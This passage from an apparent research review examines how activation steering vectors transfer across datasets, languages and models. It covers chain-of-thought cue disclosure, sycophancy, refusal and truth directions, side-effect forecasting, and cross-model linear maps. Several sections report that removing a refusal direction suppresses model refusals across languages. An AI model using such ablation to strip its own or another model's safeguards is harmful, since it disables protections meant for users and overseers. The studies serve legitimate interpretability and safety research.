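Both methods improved results on both new question sets, so the vectors must encode something useful beyond TruthfulQA. But the adaptive method's lead over inference-time intervention shrank from 9.4 points on TruthfulQA to 2.8 on Natural Questions and 1.1 on TriviaQA. Most of the adaptive method's added benefit was therefore specific to TruthfulQA, and comparing the methods on that dataset alone would greatly overestimate the difference between them.

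### Where a vector comes from and where it is used

When a vector fails on a new dataset, the vector may be too narrow, or the dataset may be hard to steer with any vector. Telling which requires testing vectors from several settings in all the others. Nguyen, Cox and colleagues did this for a behaviour related to honesty in *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026). They gave models multiple-choice questions with a cue pointing to a wrong answer, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours it, and checked whether the model's written reasoning mentioned the cue. Their main vector is the average activation for reasoning that mentions the cue minus the average for reasoning that doesn't.

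Steering reliably increased mentions of the cue only in Gemma 3 12B, the largest of three models. The share of Gemma's replies that mentioned the cue rose by 26 percentage points on MMLU, 10 on a set of reasoning puzzles and about 7 on GPQA, a set of hard science questions. Steering did not make Gemma follow the cues noticeably more often, which suggests that it mainly affected whether the model mentioned them.

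These averages also combine opposite changes. The table shows what happened to individual replies from Gemma 3 12B on GPQA, with net changes calculated before rounding:

| Cue | Began to mention it | Stopped mentioning it | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professor's opinion | 22% | 16% | +6 |
| Hidden metadata | 19% | 15% | +4 |
| Hint about the grading code | 15% | 15% | +1 |
| Improper insider tip | 28% | 9% | +18 |

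For the grading hint, steering changed almost a third of the replies but had almost no net effect. Any disturbance early in a long piece of reasoning can change what follows, so not all of the improvements happened because steering favours disclosure.

When Nguyen and colleagues transferred a vector to a new setting, its effect depended mainly on that setting. Across the three models, the effect correlated with that of the new setting's own vector at 0.87 for transfer between cues and 0.97 for transfer between datasets. It correlated with the transferred vector's effect in its original setting at only 0.11 and 0.22. For example, vectors from each of the three datasets made Qwen mention the cue more often on GPQA, including vectors that had no effect on the datasets they came from.

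The high correlations are partly an artefact, because both effects in each comparison came from the same test questions and the same unsteered replies. When Nguyen and colleagues measured the two effects on separate halves of the questions, the correlations fell to 0.41 for cues and 0.75 for datasets. Halving the sample also adds noise. Corrected for that noise, the results were still consistent with a very strong relationship, though the estimate for cues is imprecise.

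The vectors may share a component that has a stronger effect in some settings than in others. In Gemma 3 12B, three of the four cue vectors had cosine similarities of 0.49 to 0.82 with one another. But the vector from the reasoning puzzles still transferred, even though it was not aligned with those from the other datasets. The four cue vectors also acted at very different depths, between layers 7 and 41 of 48. Alternatively, almost any disturbance may lead the model to mention the cue in some settings. Testing random vectors of the same length in each setting would help distinguish these explanations.

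Raj's sycophancy results show a similar pattern. Over the 16 conditions, the transferred vector's effect on the new subject has a correlation of about 0.70 with the effect of that subject's own vector, and about 0.35 with the transferred vector's effect on its original subject. Without the two conditions with the largest effects, both from Llama 3.1, the correlations are about 0.63 and −0.02. Sixteen conditions are too few to be conclusive, and they share test questions in the same way. Still, both studies suggest that a strong effect on the original dataset is weak evidence of a strong effect elsewhere.

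### From multiple choice to open-ended answers

Raj also gave the steered models 24 open-ended prompts for each of three behaviours, and a language model scored the replies from 0 to 4 for how strongly they showed the behaviour. The sycophancy scores were consistent with the multiple-choice results, averaging 1.35 with steering away from sycophancy, 2.29 without steering and 2.77 with steering towards it.

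The vectors for refusal and hallucination did not transfer in this way. Steering towards refusal gave a score of 2.51, slightly below the unsteered 2.62, although steering away from it reduced refusal somewhat. For hallucination, the score rose from 1.86 to about 2.08 whichever way Raj steered. The hallucination vector therefore gave no control over how much the models hallucinated in open-ended answers, even though it reliably moved TruthfulQA answers in both directions.

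These scores leave out the worst failures. Raj excluded 12 of 288 sets of replies because each contained at least one reply that was still unfinished at the 4,096-token limit. All 12 came from steered Llama 3.1, in the refusal and hallucination tests. No human checked the judge's scores, and 24 prompts per behaviour is a small sample, but the contrast with sycophancy is large enough to take seriously.

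The failure on refusal applies to vectors computed from multiple-choice answers, since the refusal direction that Arditi and colleagues computed from whole requests did make models refuse open-ended requests. The accuracy limit may also have contributed, because it kept Raj's steering fairly weak, and stronger steering might have produced more refusals. *Beyond a Single Direction* (Yang, Meier and colleagues, 2026) found that when a model writes out its reasoning before replying, the reasoning weakens simple steering of refusal.

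### Vectors from a single example

A single example might be enough to make a steering vector, if a vector's origin matters as little as the faithfulness results suggest. Instead of taking a difference in means, researchers can optimise a vector to make the model more or less likely to write a chosen text in response to one prompt. *Do safety-relevant LLM steering vectors optimized on a single example generalize?* reports that such vectors can change a model's behaviour on many other prompts. The results varied widely with the training example, so the best vector is a poor guide to how a typical one would perform. The post suggests testing each vector on a few validation prompts before relying on it.

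A steering vector can suppress a phrase on new prompts without suppressing the behaviour that the phrase accompanies. In an experiment on false statements, Gemma 2 2B had to continue a reply that called Albert Einstein a musician. Without steering, it usually wrote something like "Just kidding!" and then gave the correct facts. Vectors optimised on one example removed phrases of this kind from every reply, and so did a difference in means, but the model still went back to the correct facts without announcing the change. A test that only searched the replies for "Just kidding!" would not have detected this.

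Nguyen and colleagues also used optimised vectors, including one trained towards a general statement about considering any hints in the problem. On MMLU, this vector worked about as well in Gemma 3 12B as the difference in means, and all four of their methods raised mentions of the cue by 24 to 28 points.

### Side effects on other behaviours

When a steering vector transfers well to new prompts, its side effects transfer too. The most familiar side effect of refusal vectors is over-refusal, but steering can change many other behaviours that nobody thought to measure.

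In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) measured 67 behaviours, from concision to detecting harmful intent, in two Gemma 3 models and Qwen2.5 7B. They steered towards and away from each behaviour they could reliably control, and a judge model scored the replies to 96 varied prompts from 1 to 4 on all 67 behaviours. Between 33% and 50% of behaviour pairs showed a significant side effect. The typical significant effect was 0.20 to 0.25 points over the full range of steering strengths, while random vectors changed scores by about 0.007.

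A single trade-off between elaborate and terse replies explained about 64% of the variation in these effects. Many vectors with different names therefore partly control how much the model elaborates. This matters for factuality because longer answers contain more claims that could be wrong.

The side effects were often asymmetric. Where two behaviours affected each other, the effects had opposite signs in 18% to 26% of cases. In Gemma 3 4B, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Cosine similarity is symmetric, so it cannot predict these differences. Even its best-performing variant explained at most 23% of the variation in side effects. Raj likewise found only a weak rank correlation (0.29) between the cosine similarity of two vectors and the effect of steering with one on the behaviour the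 other targets.

A vector's cosine similarity with the refusal direction did not correlate positively with its measured effect on refusal. Developers therefore can't rely on a low cosine similarity to show that a vector for, say, concision won't weaken a model's safeguards, and have to test refusal directly.

To predict side effects before steering, Ong and colleagues estimated how a push at one layer changes the activations a few layers later. They fitted a matrix $W$ that predicts the later activations from the earlier ones, and trained a probe $r_j$ for each behaviour at the later layer, all on ordinary unsteered text. The predicted effect of steering behaviour $i$ on behaviour $j$ is

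$$\hat{M}_{ij} = (W v_i)\cdot r_j$$

where $v_i$ is the steering vector. Unlike cosine similarity, this can be asymmetric. Suppose the vectors and the probes for A and B are both (1,0) and (0,1), and $W$ turns (1,0) into (1,0.5) and (0,1) into (−0.5,1). Steering A then raises B by 0.5, and steering B lowers A by 0.5, although the two vectors are at right angles.

The method got the sign right for 68% to 78% of the side effects it predicted to be largest (the top tenth), compared with 50% to 58% for always guessing the more common sign. It was much less accurate at ranking side effects, with a rank correlation of 0.27 to 0.39 with the measured effects. That was better than plain cosine similarity, at 0.14 to 0.28, but far below the 0.79 to 0.91 between repeated measurements. Using the real change in activations instead of the prediction from $W$ improved the ranking only slightly, so most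 of the error comes from the probes.

The size of a side effect depended mostly on the behaviour it affected. Ong and colleagues' own method predicted the largest side effects less well than looking at which behaviours other vectors usually disturb. A developer with limited time could therefore first test the behaviours that earlier vectors have disturbed most, whatever the new vector is for.

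## Transfer across languages and models

A refusal or truth vector can transfer in three senses. A vector computed from English prompts may also work on German prompts in the same model. The method of collecting examples and subtracting their average activations may also work in a new model. Or a vector from one model may work in another after being translated into the second model's activation space.

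The refusal result from 13 chat models supports the claim that the recipe transfers, but not that the models' directions correspond, because Arditi and colleagues computed a new direction for each model. If someone reordered the coordinates of a model's activations and rearranged its weights to match, the model would give the same replies and the recipe would work just as well, but the old refusal vector would push along the wrong coordinates.

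### One vector in many languages

In *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) machine-translated harmful and harmless English requests into 13 languages. They call a language safety-aligned if the model reliably refuses harmful requests in it. Llama 3.1 8B complied with 1.9% of harmful requests in English and 3.5% in German, but 82.9% in Yoruba.

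Removing a refusal direction derived from one safety-aligned language also suppressed most refusals in the others, which is causal evidence that refusal in these languages depends on a shared component. Adding a direction derived from English, German or Thai reduced compliance with harmful requests to nearly zero in most languages. The effect was weaker in Yoruba, where the English direction lowered Gemma 2 9B's compliance from 58% to 28%.

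The directions from different languages were also roughly parallel. This is weaker evidence of a shared representation of refusal, because the harmful and harmless requests came from different English datasets, and translation preserves their topics and much of their style. Directions that encoded topic would be parallel across languages too. The addition tests used only harmful requests, so they do not show how many harmless requests the steered models would have refused in each language.

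### Languages in which the model seldom refuses

Ivanova (2026), in *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, added Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik to the dataset and tested Qwen2.5 14B. The table shows how often the model complied with harmful requests:

| Language | No steering | English direction added |
|---|---|---|
| Belarusian | 24% | 1% |
| Bashkir | 88% | 41% |
| Tajik | 92% | 43% |

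Ivanova describes the effect on Bashkir and Tajik as partial, since the model still complied with over 40% of the requests. But the English direction changed about twice as many replies in these languages as in Belarusian, so it clearly has some effect in all three.

Directions computed from the low-resource languages themselves gave a different result. In removal tests, the English and Belarusian directions worked in most of the other languages, while the Bashkir and Tajik directions mostly failed, even in their own languages. Ivanova's conclusion that these two directions failed on every target language is too strong, because the Tajik direction substantially affected refusal in Belarusian.

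The contrast pairs probably explain this. In English, the model refused nearly all the harmful requests and answered the harmless ones, so the difference in means includes refusal. In Bashkir, it answered 88% of the harmful requests, so both sets were mostly requests it answered. In the three-axis example, if the model refused only 12% of harmful requests, the difference would change from (4, 3, 0) to about (4, 0.36, 0), and its cosine similarity with the refusal axis would fall from 0.60 to 0.09.

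Wang and colleagues reduced this problem by discarding harmful prompts that the model was inclined to answer. This filtering is hard in a language where the model rarely refuses. At a refusal rate of 12%, a researcher would need more than 1,000 harmful prompts to find 128 that the model refuses.

A lack of refusals does not fully explain the failure, because the remaining harm component should still be able to cause refusal. The harm component may also be weaker in these languages. Ivanova used the silhouette score, which is higher when clusters are tighter and farther apart, to measure the separation between harmful and harmless requests, and found 0.356 for English but only 0.046 for Bashkir. The choice of layer may also matter. The English direction came from layer 30, where the Bashkir direction was at a right angle to it, but the two were most similar around layers 35 to 40. The translations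 are also uncertain, since Ivanova checked them using knowledge of Russian, Turkish and Farsi rather than native knowledge of the three languages. Finally, the compliance rate counts every reply that isn't a refusal, including confused ones.

### A harm signal that is present but too low

A model that answers a harmful request in Yoruba may not recognise the harm, or it may recognise it and still not refuse. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (Aziz, Hanif and Koto, 2026) tests these two explanations in three models and 23 languages. On average, the models refused 87.9% of harmful requests in ten high-resource languages and 43.9% in six low-resource ones, including Yoruba, Khmer and Amharic.

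Aziz and colleagues computed one harmfulness direction from the ten high-resource languages and used it as a probe in the others. Its AUROC was above 0.85 in most languages, even where the model seldom refused. But harmful requests scored lower in low-resource languages than in high-resource ones.

AUROC does not detect such a shift because it depends only on the order of the scores. Suppose a model refuses any request that scores above 5. In English, harmless requests score 1 and harmful ones 9, so the model refuses only the harmful ones. If the scores in Yoruba are 0 and 4, the AUROC is still 1, but the model refuses nothing. As this account predicts, adding the direction restored many refusals in low-resource languages, though this required a higher steering strength than in high-resource ones. Some requests still did not produce a refusal, so low scores are not the only cause.

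Wang and colleagues attributed greater compliance with harmful requests in some languages to poor separation between harmful and harmless requests. Their figures fit that explanation badly. Llama 3.1 8B separated the two better in Yoruba (silhouette score 0.32) than in German (0.22), but it was far more likely to comply with harmful requests in Yoruba.

If the scores have mainly shifted, a few examples in the new language should be enough to set a better threshold. Aziz and colleagues trained a small classifier on the high-resource languages and adjusted it with 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples from the target language. The classifier then decides whether to steer towards refusal or away from it. They measured selectivity, the refusal rate on harmful requests minus the rate on harmless ones:

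| Method | Selectivity in low-resource languages |
|---|---|
| No steering | 34.1 |
| Conditional activation steering | 33.6 |
| AdaSteer, another adaptive method | 6.8 |
| Calibrated classifier with steering | 54.5 |

The first row is the unsteered models' refusal rate on harmful prompts (43.9%) minus their rate on harmless ones (9.8%). By this measure, Lee and colleagues' conditional method did no better than no steering, and AdaSteer did much worse. The calibrated classifier did better than no steering, though for Llama this depended on having the target-language examples.

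A higher refusal rate can be misleading if the model also refuses harmless requests. In *Latent Space Refusal Anchoring for Low-Resource African Languages*, Faruna (2026) used an English direction to increase refusal in Yoruba, Igbo, Igala and Hausa. At the highest strength in Hausa, Qwen2.5 7B refused about 55% of harmful requests but also 50% of harmless ones. Llama 3 8B refused nearly every harmless request. In a manual check, many apparent refusals from the smaller models turned out to express only uncertainty about the language.

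Faruna also reports that the method fails in Arabic, but the figures are unreliable. Llama 3 8B already refused 90% of harmful Arabic requests, so its refusal rate could rise by at most 10 percentage points, yet one table gives a rise of 21.

### Steering behaviour and language together

A vector may also need a different strength in each language when the behaviour is something other than refusal. Gurgurov, Maurya and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Compositional Activation Steering Across Languages and Behaviors with Contextual Gates* with seven attributes, including truthfulness, refusal, formality and humour, each steered in both directions. They asked nine models to show a behaviour while writing in one of nine languages. One vector controlled the language, and another, derived only from English data, controlled the behaviour.

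Both vectors were differences in means, with a separate one for each layer. Instead of a fixed strength, a gate computed the strength from the current activation:

$$\alpha_\ell = w_\ell \cdot h_\ell + b_\ell, \qquad h_\ell \leftarrow h_\ell + \alpha_\ell d_\ell$$

Here $d_\ell$ is the fixed direction at layer $\ell$, and training adjusts only $w_\ell$ and $b_\ell$. Gurgurov and colleagues first trained each attribute's gate separately, then trained the language and behaviour gates together. Joint training matters because each vector changes the activations that the other vector's gate takes as input.

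The table shows scores out of 100 for controlling language and behaviour together, averaged over all the models and behaviours:

| Method | All nine languages | English | Arabic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jointly trained gates | 82.5 | 82.5 | 79.7 |
| Prompting | 72.4 | 73.3 | 69.2 |
| Separately trained gates | 64.8 | 71.2 | 57.7 |
| Constant strength | 49.6 | 70.6 | 26.5 |

In English, the plain differences in means did nearly as well as prompting, but they did very badly in Arabic. Since the gated methods used the same directions, the poor results come largely from how strongly the directions were applied. The constant-strength version might also have done better if it had added a vector at a single layer, as most steering studies do, instead of at every layer.

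Besides how well the English behaviour vectors transfer, these scores count whether the model wrote in the right language and answered the question, so the low score in Arabic could come from the language vector. The jointly trained gates also had an advantage over prompting because they were trained on examples of each combination of language and behaviour. They did work in six languages that Gurgurov and colleagues had not used to build them, including Hindi and Czech. The averages cover all the behaviours, so they can't be used to tell how well truthfulness in particular transfers.

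Gating also damaged general knowledge less than constant steering strengths did. On four benchmarks, two Llama models averaged 70.7% without steering, 63.9% with jointly trained gates and 41.6% with constant strengths.

### From a base model to its chat version

A base model and the chat model trained from it have activations with the same number of dimensions and largely the same coordinate system, so researchers can try a steering vector from one directly in the other.

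Du, Li and colleagues (2025) found in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* that truth directions survive post-training well. They gave Llama 3.1 8B factual statements to label "TRUE" or "FALSE" and measured how far steering moved the probabilities of the two labels, as a share of the greatest possible change. Across six sets of statements, the chat model's own direction achieved 0.62 to 0.88 and the base model's achieved 0.66 to 0.90. Both directions came from the token just before the label, so they may partly represent the upcoming word, and that representation would also transfer between the models.

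Refusal directions transferred less well. The table shows the share of harmless requests that each version refused after Du and colleagues added a direction:

| Source of the direction | Added to the intermediate version | Added to the final chat version |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 85% | 8% |
| Intermediate version | 100% | 98% |
| Final chat version | not tested | 100% |

The intermediate version had been trained on example conversations but had not gone through the later training stages. An effect of 85% is large, although Du and colleagues say the base direction generally can't steer either version. The removal tests support their conclusion better, since removing the base direction had little effect on either version's refusals of harmful requests.

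The base model refused only 21% of harmful requests, so its contrast pairs have the same weakness as the Bashkir pairs. The resulting vector probably encodes harmfulness much more than refusal. It may also have been too short, because Du and colleagues added each vector at its natural length without trying other strengths.

A base model may still contain the chat direction even when the base and chat directions have low cosine similarity. Arditi and colleagues found that refusal directions from chat models also separated harmful from harmless requests in the corresponding base models. They suggest that chat training repurposes an existing representation for refusal. A direction can separate two sets of activations even if it makes up only a small part of the difference between their averages.

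Two models trained differently from the same base can also share directions. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) tested ten traits in two versions of OLMo-3 7B, one of which writes out its reasoning. It found that each version's directions helped to predict text expressing the traits from the other version, but directions from a different model family did not.

### Translating a direction into another model

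Models trained separately have no common coordinate system. Their activations may differ in size, and even if the sizes match, the first coordinate in one model has no particular relation to the first in the other. Researchers therefore run the same texts through both models and fit a linear map from one set of activations to the other:

$$h_B \approx M_{A\to B}\,h_A + b_{A\to B}$$

Here $h_A$ and $h_B$ are the two models' activations for the same text. Sadeghi and Becker fitted maps on 12,800 Wikipedia sentences and partial sentences, with no labels for truth or any other concept. Using neutral text makes the test fairer, because a map fitted on true and false statements could learn to turn one model's truth difference into the other's. Successful transfer would then be weak evidence that the models already represented truth in corresponding ways.

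A steering vector is a change in an activation. If $h_A$ moves by $\delta$, the mapped activation moves by

$$\left(M_{A\to B}(h_A+\delta)+b_{A\to B}\right)-\left(M_{A\to B}h_A+b_{A\to B}\right)=M_{A\to B}\,\delta$$

The offset cancels, so a steering vector goes through the forward map without it. *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis* (2025), an earlier study of steering large models with vectors from small ones, instead adds the offset to the mapped vector. This shifts every mapped vector by the same amount, so opposite vectors no longer map to opposite vectors.

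A probe needs a different rule because it turns an activation into a score. To use model A's probe $w_A$ in model B, we need to estimate A's activation from B's, using a separately fitted reverse map $M_{B\to A}$:

$$w_A\cdot h_A \approx w_A\cdot(M_{B\to A}h_B+b_{B\to A}) = (M_{B\to A}^{\top}w_A)\cdot h_B + \text{constant}$$

The probe for model B is therefore $M_{B\to A}^{\top}w_A$, where $\top$ denotes the transpose. Suppose model B's representations match model A's, except that the first coordinate is ten times as large. The steering vector (1,1) becomes (10,1), because the same change is ten times larger along B's first coordinate. The probe (1,1) becomes (0.1,1), because its first weight must cancel the larger scale. Using (10,1) as the probe would give the first coordinate 100 times too much weight relative to the second.

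The choice of rule makes a large difference. When Sadeghi and Becker translated probes into Gemma with the forward map, the probes kept between −10% and 17% of the above-chance performance of Gemma's own probe. With the transposed reverse map, they kept 86% to 91%.

### How much survives translation

Sadeghi and Becker translated probe directions and difference-in-means directions between the Llama, Qwen and Gemma models in which they had compared probing with steering. For probes, they report the translated probe's AUROC above chance (0.5) as a share of that of the target model's own probe. If the target's own probe has an AUROC of 0.97 and the translated one has 0.90, the share is 0.40/0.47, or 85%. For steering, they compare the effects of the translated difference in means and the target's own when both have the same side effect on neutral text.

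| From → to | Truth: probing kept | Truth: steering kept | Sentiment: probing kept | Sentiment: steering kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama → Qwen | 81% | 64% | 89% | 93% |
| Llama → Gemma | 89% | 44% | 86% | 72% |
| Qwen → Llama | 83% | 54% | 91% | 65% |
| Qwen → Gemma | 88% | 53% | 91% | 70% |
| Gemma → Llama | 91% | 62% | 91% | 70% |
| Gemma → Qwen | 89% | 69% | 91% | 81% |

Steering transferred less well than probing in 11 of the 12 cases. But Sadeghi and Becker had decided in advance to call a direction strongly shared if retention was 80% or more and weakly shared if it was below 50%. By those criteria, nine cases were inconclusive, mostly because retention for steering fell between the two thresholds. The 12 cases also come from only three models and two concepts, so they are not independent.

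Part of the gap between probes and steering comes from comparing AUROC with a steering effect. When AUROC is close to 1, a probe can lose much of the separation between the two groups with little change in AUROC. The translated probes kept 65% to 79% of that separation, measured in standard deviations. By this measure, steering kept less than the probes in nine cases, including all six truthfulness cases, compared with 11 by AUROC. For directions towards "unknown", steering kept less in all six pairs by both measures.

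The maps also explained only 13% to 47% of the variation in activations on the truth and sentiment texts, compared with 48% to 70% on neutral text. Some of the lost steering effect may therefore come from inaccurate maps rather than a real difference between the models.

A translated vector can steer the target model without resembling that model's own vector. The sentiment vectors translated into Gemma had cosine similarities of −0.17 and −0.02 with Gemma's difference-in-means vector, but had 72% and 70% of that vector's effect. Gemma's own vector contains a large component that has little to do with sentiment, which lowers its similarity to other vectors that steer sentiment well.

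*Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?* (2026) also found that maps fitted on images let emotion vectors derived from text steer other vision-language models, although their cosine similarity with the target models' own vectors was only 0.18 to 0.29.

### Related and unrelated models

Several studies have moved steering vectors between models of different sizes in the same family. *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025), which introduced the separate rules for probes and steering vectors, transferred vectors for the language of a reply between Gemma 2 2B and 9B. *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings* (2025) fitted its map between models on the vectors they use to score output tokens, which did not require running any text through them. In most cases, vectors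 from smaller Llama 3 models affected the 8-billion-parameter model much as its own vectors did.

*VERS* (2026) covers the widest range of model sizes. A direction from a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model made larger Qwen3 models, up to 235 billion parameters, write shorter reasoning with fewer expressions of doubt. Each model needed a newly chosen steering strength, so translating a direction does not reliably give the strength to use.

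Refusal directions may transfer less well between model families than within them. *Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps* (2026) found that a refusal-related direction from a small Llama model had a strong effect in larger Llama models but a much weaker one in two Qwen models. The results varied greatly between methods of matching the models' layers, so a failed transfer could result from a poor choice of layers.

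*Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* (Agarwal, 2026) tested translated directions across all 20 ordered pairs of five models. They succeeded in 71.0% of cases, compared with 68.0% for the target models' own directions, a difference that was not statistically significant. The baseline was already 65.7%, so even the models' own directions added little, and matching them is weak evidence of good transfer.
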